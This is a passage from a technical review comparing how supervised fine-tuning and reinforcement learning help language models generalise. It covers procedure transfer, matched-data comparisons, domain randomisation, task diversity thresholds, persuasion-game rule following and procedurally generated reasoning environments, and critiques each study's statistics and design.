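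The training problems came from four generators. One produces encyclopaedia articles about fictional people, with questions about them, and the others produce arithmetic word problems, family trees, and knights and knaves puzzles. Models were trained with RL on 10,000 problems from each generator, then tested on 500 questions from each of five public datasets. The prompts included the documents needed to answer the questions, along with irrelevant ones.

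After training on the fictional articles, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had F1 scores between 56% and 131% higher across all five datasets. F1 measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can also score better just by learning the required answer format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding some models only for format. The table compares these models' F1 scores on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions based on Wikipedia, with those of models trained on the arithmetic problems.

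| Model | Before training | RL, format only | RL, arithmetic | SFT, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that format explains none of the gain in the Qwen3 models. This is convincing for the smaller model, but format training alone produced 0.05 of the larger model's 0.07 improvement, and each score in the format test has a standard error of about 0.02. Format mattered even more for the older Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 without any training on answering questions.

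The gain in the smaller model is still good evidence against a narrow form of the fourth view, because arithmetic problems and questions about Wikipedia look very different. But both require the model to work out one result and use it to find the next. The questions about fictional articles are even more similar to those in the real datasets, with up to nine steps compared with two to six. During training, the models also produced correct intermediate answers more often on two of the real datasets. This suggests that the models got better at a procedure they could already use to some extent, and learned to apply it to new material.

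### From economics problems to games

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested a larger change in task, from written economics questions to games against another player. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained it with SFT on 868 worked solutions, then with RL on 1,800 questions. Accuracy on 300 new questions rose from 48% to 60% after SFT and to 63% after RL.

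The model then played ten games against itself, 20 times each. Zhou and colleagues counted how often play ended in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The average rate rose from 59% to 69%, which is probably not due to chance. However, two games account for about three quarters of the gain, and the results got worse in two others.

In ten further games against GPT-4o-mini, the average win rate rose from 49% to 56%. With only ten rounds of each game, the increase could easily be due to chance.

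Zhou and colleagues argue that training gave the model general principles of economic rationality. But the training questions already covered game theory, including repeated games and the equilibria of payoff tables written out in words. In one game, the model after RL named the relevant type of equilibrium and worked backwards from the final moves, while the model after SFT went through the payoffs informally. The RL model seems to apply textbook methods more reliably to games it hadn't seen.

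Nim is a small test of a different procedure. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and in most positions the winning move depends on the binary digits of the pile sizes. Piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. A good player takes two objects from the first pile to leave 001, 100 and 101, so that every column contains an even number of 1s. Training on economics questions doesn't involve practising this, and the model won none of its ten games either before or after training. Model size can't be the reason, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won seven out of ten.

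### Learning a procedure from no successes

Success on problems that the starting model never solves would be better evidence of a new procedure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of synthetic programming problems that pretrained models fail to solve in any of a large number of attempts. During RL, the models received almost no reward for a long time, then abruptly improved to near-perfect accuracy.

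Repeated failure can't rule out a rare ability, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Still, RL couldn't produce a change this large just by making a common success slightly more common.

The trained models also did well on new problems from the same families and on new combinations of their skills. Sun and colleagues found weaker results for combinations in mathematics. The trained models remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. RL could apparently teach a procedure that the starting model almost never used, as long as the training problems rewarded it, but training on other problems rarely led the model to discover such a procedure.

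## Whether the data or the training method makes the difference

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually change the training data along with the method. Suppose both methods use the same 10,000 hands of General Points. The SFT model may train on 10,000 correct answers from a solver. An RL model that attempts each hand eight times trains on 80,000 of its own answers, many of them wrong, with a score for each. If the RL model then does better when J counts as 11, the cause could be RL itself, the larger number of answers, or training on answers the model wrote itself.

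### What a fair comparison holds equal

Training SFT and RL on the same prompts is easy but leaves much of the comparison unspecified. Matching the number of answers can mean counting only the correct ones or all of them. Even when the totals are equal, the data isn't fully matched, because RL uses a score for every answer while SFT treats every answer as one to copy.

Computation is harder to match between SFT and RL. A researcher can count only the computation used to update the weights, or also include the computation used to write the answers, which are written during training in RL and before training in SFT. If an RL-trained model wrote the answers for SFT, the full total for SFT includes the earlier RL run.

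The source and content of the answers can matter as much as their number. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used the same SFT method to train two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to the same mathematics problems, one with long reasoning and the other with only the final write-up. The version trained with reasoning scored 63.3% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 48.3% for the version without it. On a test of following instructions, the version with reasoning scored lower, at 68.9% compared with 71.7%.

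A fair comparison also needs a rule for choosing the checkpoint, because scores on other tasks can dip before they recover. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the instruction-following score started at 64.2%, was lower after one pass through the data that included reasoning, and was 68.9% after eight passes.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied several of these conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. They then tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including questions on science, medicine, planning and flight bookings. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the twelve others.

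The SFT experiments began with one correct answer per problem. One dataset came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and another from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. With both datasets, SFT matched RL in mathematics but did worse than RL on the general tests.

They then enlarged the SFT data to match what the model had seen during RL. Using 39,623 examples, the number of correct answers seen in RL, brought the general average to slightly below RL's. When they added 98,641 answers with wrong results to reach the total seen in RL, SFT on RL-written answers matched RL's average.

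| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Answers used | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

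Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than RL, but the results support a tie much better than a win. The last row's lead of 0.6 points is about equal to the standard error of the difference, and each figure comes from a single training run. That row is also the best of several mixtures, chosen on the same tests. With larger shares of Qwen3-14B answers, the average fell to 42.9 and then 41.3. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for RL.

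The source of the answers made a bigger difference than their number. Training on about nine times as many answers from Qwen3-14B added less than two points, while the same increase in answers from the RL-trained model added five. With the full dataset, scores for the two sources differed by seven points.

Copying wrong answers may have helped because much of the reasoning behind them was correct. An error in the last line alone can make a solution wrong. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade a sample of the wrong solutions, and one rated the reasoning entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones didn't improve the score (43.4 against 43.7), though that was only a tenth of them.

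More data also means more training, so Hou and colleagues repeated the smaller datasets in training until the computation was about equal. The general scores fell as the number of distinct answers fell. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports nearly the opposite. For the same computation, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. However, Hou and colleagues mostly reduced the number of answers per problem, while the other experiment reduced the number of problems and used long solutions that may take several passes to learn.

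None of the twelve benchmarks tests a changed rule. A question about medicine or a flight booking doesn't contradict anything in the mathematics problems, so there are no conflict items and no old-rule score. The results show whether practice in mathematics carries over to other subjects, but not whether an SFT model trained on 138,264 answers would count J as 11 after always seeing it count as 10.

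### Scores below chance

Some of the scores are too low to measure what the models know. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL, and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem. Even if the SFT model was only guessing, a score of 1.1% would mean that the scoring program found an answer in only about 11% of its responses.

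The answer format is a likely cause. The RL prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and a program that looks for the answer elsewhere could miss it. Response length is another possible cause. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that models write very long responses early in training on long reasoning, and a response that reaches the length limit may end before it gives an answer. In those experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 55.2% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning and 69.5% after SFT on mathematics. Qwen3-8B-Base is newer than Qwen2.5-7B, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why its starting score is six times as high.

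Hou and colleagues' scores don't distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones, and this affects their main comparison. Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, the RL model averages 44.7 on the other ten tests. SFT on one RL-written answer per problem averages 43.2, which cuts its gap with RL from 5.1 points to 1.5. The 70/30 mixture averages 44.5, which cuts its gap from 3.7 points to 0.2. So these two versions of SFT may have done little damage to general reasoning for the larger datasets to repair. Hou and colleagues don't report separate test scores for those datasets, so it is unclear how much of the later gain came from better reasoning and how much from readable answers.

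The same doubt applies to the improvement from RL. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly 90% of it, and on three of those the untrained model scored below 22%. Five other tests moved by one point or less. A model that answers in the wrong format has still failed to adapt, but a developer can fix that far more easily than a loss of reasoning.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers per problem to the variety of methods in them. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which gave a list of 138, from unit conversion to generating functions. A few methods were very common and most were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A dataset with one RL-written answer per problem covered 101 methods, one with eight answers per problem covered 132, and the answers written during RL covered 137.

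Hou and colleagues also replaced every solution that used a rare method with a different one and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times and was right in 40 of those cases. The model trained on the unfiltered answers used them 550 times and was right in 108. So rare methods in the training data make a model use them more. But Hou and colleagues don't report the filtered model's overall accuracy, and the counts of right answers depend on the same doubtful scoring.

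A theorem about a much simpler network supports the explanation. Each training question has many correct answers, each tied to its own clue in the prompt, and one answer dominates the SFT data. Each test prompt contains only one clue, so only one answer is right. RL learns every method equally well and almost always succeeds in the test. SFT does as well if the method the test requires makes up a large enough share of its training answers, but succeeds at most half the time if that share is very small.

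With K methods, "large enough" means a share of at least 1/log K, and "very small" means at most 1/K. The theorem concerns large K, but as a rough illustration, these thresholds would be about 20% and 0.7% for 138 methods. At most four methods could reach the upper threshold, so the guarantee for SFT covers only a few common methods.

The condition also fits the experiment poorly, because the theorem depends on a method's share of the answers and the experiment counts how many times the method appears. Drawing eight answers per problem instead of one makes a rare method appear about eight times as often, but its expected share stays the same.

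The theorem's result for RL also depends on favourable conditions. The network starts with equal attention to every clue, and RL optimises the exact average reward, so learning doesn't depend on happening to sample a rare answer. A pretrained model starts with biases, and reinforcing its own successful answers can preserve them, as with the two formulas for J, 4, 2, 8.

### One problem as code, a graph or a story

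*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) varies how a problem is presented but keeps the calculation the same. (This Lin is not the one who led the Sokoban experiments.) In one problem, making a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5. The first two steps can happen at the same time, so the shortest total is 35 minutes. The same problem can appear as a graph whose longest path the model must find, or as a Python function whose output it must predict.

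They trained models on 1,364 problems in one of three forms (code, graphs or ordinary language) and tested them on 225 problems in each form. They compared four training methods: SFT on answers alone, SFT on reasoning from a stronger model, SFT on the model's own correct solutions, and RL. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and had 1 to 8 billion weights. No method reliably transferred what a model had learned from code or graphs to problems in ordinary language. RL did best on the form used in training, but much of its lead disappeared on the other two.

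In one error, a small Qwen model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps in a fishing trip, which total 85 minutes. The shortest possible time is 80 minutes, because buying a pole and buying bait can happen at the same time. The model had learned to find the longest path when the prompt showed a graph, but it didn't recognise the same structure in a description of errands.

Training on graphs first and ordinary language second worked much better. The table shows the share of ordinary-language problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved.

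| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| RL on language, 80 steps | 69.8% |
| RL on graphs, 40 steps, then on language, 40 steps | 78.2% |
| RL on language, 40 steps, then on graphs, 40 steps | 43.1% |
| RL on graphs, then SFT on a stronger model's reasoning in language | 46.2% |
| SFT on bare answers in language, four passes | 24.4% |
| SFT on bare answers, two passes on graphs, then two on language | 24.9% |

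With the training method held fixed, changing the order of the data made a difference of 35 points. Variety alone didn't help, since 40 steps of RL on a mixture of graphs and language reached 38.2%, compared with 53.8% for 40 steps on language alone. Starting with code also hurt, apparently because the model learned the code version too slowly. The benefit of starting with graphs varied between models. Olmo-2-7B-Instruct gained less than two points on standard English, but 14 on the same problems in African American English.

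Lin, Hofmann and colleagues take the table as evidence that RL can be much more effective than SFT at this kind of transfer. But the comparison is uneven. The runs in the last two rows used answers without reasoning, while the RL model wrote out its reasoning. The stronger model supplied about one reasoned solution per problem, whereas RL sampled 16 answers per problem on every pass. The table has no run that used SFT with reasoning on both graphs and language, which would be the natural comparison for the best RL run.

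### RL inside SFT and SFT inside RL

The labels "SFT" and "RL" refer only to the last stage of training. Hou and colleagues' best SFT results depend on answers from a model already trained with RL on the same problems. For Sokoban and General Points, Lin and colleagues also took the reasoning in their SFT data from a model trained with RL on each game. Conversely, Chu and colleagues started RL from a model already trained with SFT.

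A tie between SFT and RL doesn't show that RL was unnecessary, because RL may have found the useful solutions and SFT may only have copied them into another set of weights. The tie would still matter to a developer who already has such solutions, but it leaves open whether SFT could have reached the same point without an earlier RL run. This question matters because the gap between the two sources in Hou and colleagues' experiment was large.

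The problem affects only some of the results that suggest the data makes the difference. In Sokoban, a search program wrote the training answers, which contained no reasoning, so the improvement from varying the names of the moves did not come from RL. Only the results that combine varied rules with reasoning need another test.

### An experiment that would separate them

The RL loss weights each answer by its advantage. If every right answer had a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0, RL would become SFT on the model's current successes. Saving those successes and replaying them in the same order, from the same starting parameters, would produce the same updates. The remaining differences are that RL also makes wrong answers less likely and keeps drawing new answers as the model changes.

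An experiment could remove these features step by step in General Points:

| Training | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full RL | New ones from the current model | Become less likely |
| RL on successes | New ones from the current model | No effect |
| SFT on RL answers | Right ones saved from the full RL run, shuffled | Left out |
| SFT on original answers | Right ones from the starting model | Left out |

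Comparing full RL with RL on successes would measure the effect of penalising mistakes. Comparing SFT on RL-written answers with SFT on original answers would measure the benefit of the RL-written ones. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues repeated SFT on the model's own correct solutions for ten rounds. This method lies between RL on successes and SFT on original answers. It did better than SFT on bare answers but worse than SFT on a stronger model's reasoning.

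All four versions would need the same hands, the same number of right answers and the same number of updates. They could share a short SFT stage to teach the answer format, because RL failed without one in Chu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers would run each version several times with J always worth 10 and several times with its value varying, then test on hands where J has a value that no version saw in training. They would choose checkpoints using only the training rules.

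If the data decide the outcome, varying the value of J should help all four versions by a similar amount, and the differences between them should be small. If the method decides, full RL should stay ahead of SFT on its own saved answers even when J was always worth 10. Both explanations could also be partly right, for example if RL helped only when the value of J never varied.

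## Whether wider randomisation teaches a rule or only a wider range

The hope that enough random variation will prepare a model for cases absent from its training comes largely from robotics. Training robots in the real world is slow and expensive, so researchers often train them in simulators, although simulated images never quite match real camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located objects in real images to within about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. They suggested that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation".

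Randomisation only works if the real case lies within or near the range covered in training. If the textures vary but the simulated camera always views the scene from above, training doesn't prepare the network for a view from the side.

Domain randomisation also has a different purpose from varying a rule. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) describes it as randomising the non-essential aspects of training. The paper traces it to Jakobi, who in 1997 recommended completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and only slightly randomising the parts that do. A cup is in the same place whatever its colour, so random colours teach the network to ignore colour. In General Points, by contrast, the model has to change its answer when J changes from 10 to 11.

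Varying J in training encourages the model to use its value, but the model could still learn either the rule itself, which works for any value, or just what to do for the values it has seen, filling in the gaps between them. Suppose the correct answer is s², and training covers s = 1, 2 and 3. A model that joins the known points with straight lines gives 6.5 at s = 2.5, where the correct answer is 6.25. If it extends the last line to s = 6, it gives 24 instead of 36. A test between s = 1 and s = 3 would hardly distinguish this model from one that squares s.

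### How many rules are enough

Several experiments have tested how much variety a model needs before it begins to solve unseen tasks. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) gives the clearest number, from small GPT-2 models trained from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each prompt gives a rule and a string. For example, the rule might be to replace "ab" with "c", which turns "xabx" into "xcx". The rule is part of the specification and the string is a task parameter, so the experimenters could vary each separately.

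In one string-rewriting experiment, the training set stayed at a million examples while the number of different rules in it varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new rules given in the prompt, even though they saw more than 3,300 examples of each rule on average.

An earlier study of the same task, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), found that even a few examples of each rule were sufficient if there were enough rules. The rules also had to differ in meaning, and making some much more common than others could reduce success unless the set was diverse enough to compensate.

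Regression experiments separate the number of tasks from how widely they are spread. A transformer (the kind of network behind language models) has to infer the relationship between pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt and predict the next output, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found a threshold in the number of training tasks. Below it, the transformer behaves as though the training tasks were the only ones possible. For example, if it had trained only on lines with slopes 1, 2 and 3, and the prompt showed points on a line with slope 2.4, it would tend to answer as if the slope were 2. Above the threshold, it fits the new line.

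The new tasks in that study come from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead restricts training to part of the task space. Each task is a set of coefficients, treated as a point on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The N training tasks come from a region whose width is set by an angle φ, and the hardest test uses tasks 175° away, almost on the opposite side of the sphere.

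The models fell into three groups, depending on both N and φ. Some solved only the training tasks, some also solved new tasks from the training region but failed outside it, and some solved tasks all over the sphere. With enough diversity, the models also handled tasks on larger or smaller spheres. So wide variation can teach something that works far outside the range of the training data. Developers should worry about the second group, because those models would pass any test on new draws from the training generator.

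These transformers were also trained from scratch, and their tasks were more alike than rules for a game often are. Every regression task can be solved by the same method, with different coefficients. Success on the far side of the sphere therefore shows that a model learned a method that works for new coefficients, but not that it can follow a new kind of rule.

The figure of 300 is not a target for fine-tuning either, because a model trained from scratch must first learn what an instruction is, unlike a pretrained model. Lin and colleagues' models could use face cards worth 5 or 7 after training on only a handful of card rules. No threshold seems to have been published for models with several billion weights, and any threshold would probably depend on the task and the starting model.

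### Which random distribution

A generator can also leave out important variety even when it draws every number at random. The best example is a series of experiments in which transformers, again trained from scratch, had to calculate a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions.

The obvious way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw each entry independently from the same distribution, which gives a Wigner matrix. Although the entries differ each time, the eigenvalues of large Wigner matrices nearly always follow the same semicircular distribution. For example, if a 100 × 100 matrix has entries with a standard deviation of 1, almost all its eigenvalues lie between −20 and 20.

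*Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) found that models trained on Wigner matrices failed on matrices with other distributions of eigenvalues. Training on a mixture of Wigner matrices with small and large entries helped somewhat. Mixing Wigner matrices with matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Gaussian or Laplace distribution gave high accuracy on every test set, including kinds of matrix that were not in the mixture. (A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, so very large values are more common than in a Gaussian one.)

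The follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), compared seven distributions and found that Wigner matrices, the default choice, were the worst for transfer. Models trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues worked on all the test sets. One likely reason is that the Gaussian and Laplace distributions include occasional large eigenvalues, whereas the semicircle distribution of Wigner eigenvalues is bounded.

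Models trained on matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues also reached 100% accuracy on matrices with only positive eigenvalues. The 2022 paper argues that this rules out interpolation between memorised examples. The result is good evidence against memorising whole matrices, but weaker evidence that the models had generalised beyond their training range, because each eigenvalue in the positive matrices was ordinary and only the combination was unusual. If n eigenvalues are drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, they are all positive with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about 3% for n = 5 and 0.1% for n = 10.

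The kind of variety in the training data also matters for transformers trained to solve systems of linear equations. *A Theory of Diversity for Random Matrices with Applications to In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that such a model can solve arbitrary systems if and only if a set built from its training matrices has a trivial centraliser, meaning that only multiples of the identity matrix commute with everything in the set. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Diagonal matrices all commute with one another, so even a million random ones would fail this condition, while a few matrices without this shared structure can satisfy it.

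### New coefficients and new rules in persuasion games

The experiments so far used networks without pretraining. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test the question more closely in fine-tuned language models. In their game, a prosecutor presents evidence from real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a language model acting as the court estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty. The prompt specifies the rule the court should use to revise its estimate, and different rules give different estimates from the same evidence.

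Suppose a court starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt becomes 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Grether's model raises the prior odds to the power α and the strength of the evidence to the power β. Here α makes no difference because the prior odds are even. With β = 0.5, the court underreacts and reaches 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, and with β = 2 it overreacts and reaches 16 / (16 + 1) = 0.94. Affine distortion mixes the Bayesian answer with some reference belief, with weight χ on the reference. If both the reference and χ are 0.5, the result is 0.65. Motivated updating also pulls the court back towards its earlier belief, but how strongly can depend on the evidence.

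Cheng and colleagues used RL to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated probability and the one the rule required. They trained one set of models on five kinds of rule with varied coefficients, then tested it on coefficients they describe as out-of-distribution. They trained another set only on Grether's model, with α and β between 0.5 and 1.5, and tested it on three other rules.

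The table gives the average error in the stated probability, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | New coefficients, before RL | New coefficients, after RL | New rules, before RL | New rules, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 ± 0.019 | 0.175 ± 0.017 | 0.281 ± 0.021 | 0.226 ± 0.017 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.266 ± 0.023 | 0.170 ± 0.020 | 0.260 ± 0.020 | 0.245 ± 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.280 ± 0.023 | 0.232 ± 0.017 | 0.255 ± 0.017 | 0.183 ± 0.013 |

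On new coefficients, RL reduced the error by 26% for Llama, 36% for Qwen and 17% for Mistral, an average of 26.5%. On new rules, the average reduction was about 18%, and Qwen's improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

But most of the new coefficients were inside the training range. The models had trained on values of α and β between 0 and 2, and the test values were from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 1.6 to 2. For affine distortion and motivated updating, training used values of χ from 0.5 to 1, while half of the test range was close to 0 and the other half close to 1. Only the values near 0, about a third of the 150 test cases, were outside the training range. The 26.5% therefore mainly reflects new values drawn from a range the models had already trained on.

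The results on new rules look quite different when the rules are separated.

| Model | Bayes' rule, before and after | Affine distortion, before and after | Motivated updating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.372 ± 0.040, 0.192 ± 0.028 | 0.235 ± 0.034, 0.225 ± 0.034 | 0.190 ± 0.035, 0.260 ± 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.313 ± 0.032, 0.216 ± 0.033 | 0.264 ± 0.031, 0.268 ± 0.030 | 0.203 ± 0.040, 0.262 ± 0.035 |
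| Mistral-7B | 0.301 ± 0.030, 0.075 ± 0.024 | 0.284 ± 0.027, 0.207 ± 0.024 | 0.184 ± 0.031, 0.267 ± 0.019 |

Nearly all the improvement came from Bayes' rule, which is Grether's model with α = β = 1, values in the middle of the training range. Motivated updating is the rule least similar to Grether's model, and the error on it rose for all three language models, clearly for Llama and Mistral. The average error on the two rules other than Bayes' rose from 0.21 to 0.24 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.27 for Qwen, and barely changed for Mistral. Training on one kind of rule with varied coefficients seems to have taught the models that kind of rule and sometimes made them worse at others. Cheng and colleagues similarly conclude that training needs to cover different kinds of rule.

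The models trained on five kinds of rule were also tested on three further rules, and the error fell in all nine comparisons. These rules are less new than they sound. One, divisible updating, gives exactly the same answers as Grether's model with α = 1 and β = 0.7 when guilt and innocence start equally likely, as they did in this test. Another, correlation neglect, treats related pieces of evidence as independent, and the models had already trained on trials where the evidence was roughly independent.

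The third is more informative. The starting probability of guilt was 0.5 in every training example, and the test changed it to 0.1. With RL on varied rules, the error fell from 0.306 to 0.204 for Llama, from 0.352 to 0.306 for Qwen and from 0.363 to 0.276 for Mistral. So the training did not make the models worse when this fixed element changed, which might have happened if they had learned to ignore it. However, the average error can't show whether they used the new value, because the two starting points sometimes lead to similar answers. Evidence that is four times as likely under guilt should give a probability of 0.31 from the new starting point and 0.8 from the old one, but very strong evidence gives a probability close to 1 from either. An old-rule score would distinguish between the two starting points, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

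Another possible explanation for the falling errors is that the models learned to judge evidence as Gemini-2.5-Pro does, without getting any better at following the rules. The prompts describe the evidence in words without saying how strong it is, but the correct answers rely on ratings by Gemini. On trials with related pieces of evidence, which were not in the training data, the correlation between Llama's beliefs and Gemini's rose from 0.09 to 0.47, which gives this explanation some support. Better judgement of evidence can't explain why motivated updating got worse, so the models must have learned something about the rules as well.

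The researchers also trained models as the prosecutor, with GPT-5-mini playing the court. Prosecutors trained against courts with different rules changed the court's belief by 2.5% to 12% more, on average, than those trained only against Bayesian courts. The test used a similar mixture of courts, which favoured the varied training. Mistral did slightly worse against Bayesian courts after the varied training, with an average gain of 0.476, compared with the maximum of 0.5 after training on Bayesian courts alone.

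### Broad collections of generators

If varying one kind of rule teaches a model only that kind, a developer might vary many more kinds. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, built 50 problem generators for subjects such as logic, planning, probability and code. Some randomise the rules as well as the problem. The planning generator, for instance, creates new actions and sets what each one requires and changes.

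These problems replaced 20% of the SFT data for four small models, which were compared with models trained for equally long on the ordinary data alone. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, improved from 33.1 to 41.7 on DROP, which tests reading combined with arithmetic, and from 43.6 to 45.3 on a set of algorithmic puzzles. Its scores on two other reasoning tests rose by about one point or less. Its general knowledge score did not fall (43.6 compared with 42.9).

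The number of generators doesn't explain these gains. *REASONING GYM* has about twice as many, but it led to lower scores on all four reasoning tests, and on the algorithmic puzzles the model scored lower than it did with ordinary data (40.7 compared with 43.6). Narrowing a collection didn't reliably improve scores either. When Sileo and colleagues kept only the 50 *REASONING GYM* tasks that had looked most useful in development, scores rose on one test but mostly fell.

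Some generators are also broken. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of the 105 *REASONING GYM* tasks, including a scoring program that gave full marks for any answer that wasn't blank. A model can't learn a rule from a task like that, however varied the problems are. The comparison between collections is uneven, because the researchers corrected their own generators during development and examined the others afterwards.

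Transfer also depended on difficulty. When a model with 360 million weights was trained on one *REASONING GYM* task at a time, the tasks it partly learned transferred best to other problems. Tasks it mastered completely transferred no better, perhaps because it had learned only a narrow set of answers, and tasks on which it made little progress generally transferred poorly. The best tasks for one model weren't always the best for another. Pairs of tasks fell in the same order for two models from the same family 84% to 94% of the time, but this order matched that of a model from a different family only 34% to 72% of the time.

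*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) shows why difficulty is a particular problem for wide randomisation in RL. It defines a level as one setting of a problem generator. In Countdown, for example, a level sets how many numbers a problem has, how large they are and which operations are allowed. Domain randomisation draws new levels from the whole range at every step, and many are too easy or too hard for the model to learn anything from them.

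The alternative looks for levels where the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem in s out of n attempts, the problem's priority is 1 − s/n, or zero if s is zero. One success in eight attempts gives 0.875, and eight successes give zero. The program trains the model mostly on levels with high average priority and slightly alters some of them to find new ones, so the problems become harder as the model improves.

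| Task | Model | Domain randomisation | Adaptive levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| Dice probabilities | Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.4% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 45.2% | 73.7% |

The differences were largest on the last two tasks, which had 500 training steps instead of 200. On dice probabilities, domain randomisation did even worse than the 31.9% reached by repeatedly drawing from a fixed set of levels. A wider range can therefore leave a model less capable if much of the training goes to problems it can't yet solve.

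The test levels used settings that no model had trained on, but they came from the same space of settings and followed the same rules. Adaptive levels can help a model cover more of that space. The experiment does not show whether the model could still solve Countdown if the rules required each number to be used twice. Sun and colleagues found in OMEGA that mastering harder instances rarely led to a new strategy.

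### Irrelevant detail in agent environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to domain randomisation in robotics. They train language models as agents that carry out a task over many steps in a simulated environment. The four environments are WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). RL on one environment usually made the model worse at the others.

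To reduce this damage, they added irrelevant text to the model's input in about half of the training episodes, leaving the goal, actions and rewards unchanged. In a household task, the text might mention that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page.

Both starting models were based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Model A was trained briefly with RL on WebShop, and Model B was trained with SFT on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The table gives the percentage-point gain in success rate on the trained environment and the average success rate on the other environments.

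| Starting model and training | Gain on trained task | Gain with irrelevant text | Others before RL | Others after RL | Others after RL with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ALFWorld | 47.2 | 47.7 | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| A, WebShop | 23.6 | 27.6 | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| A, Sokoban | 36.0 | 36.7 | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| B, ALFWorld | 60.6 | 56.6 | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| B, WebShop | 28.7 | 27.7 | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
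| B, Sokoban | 35.7 | 37.4 | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

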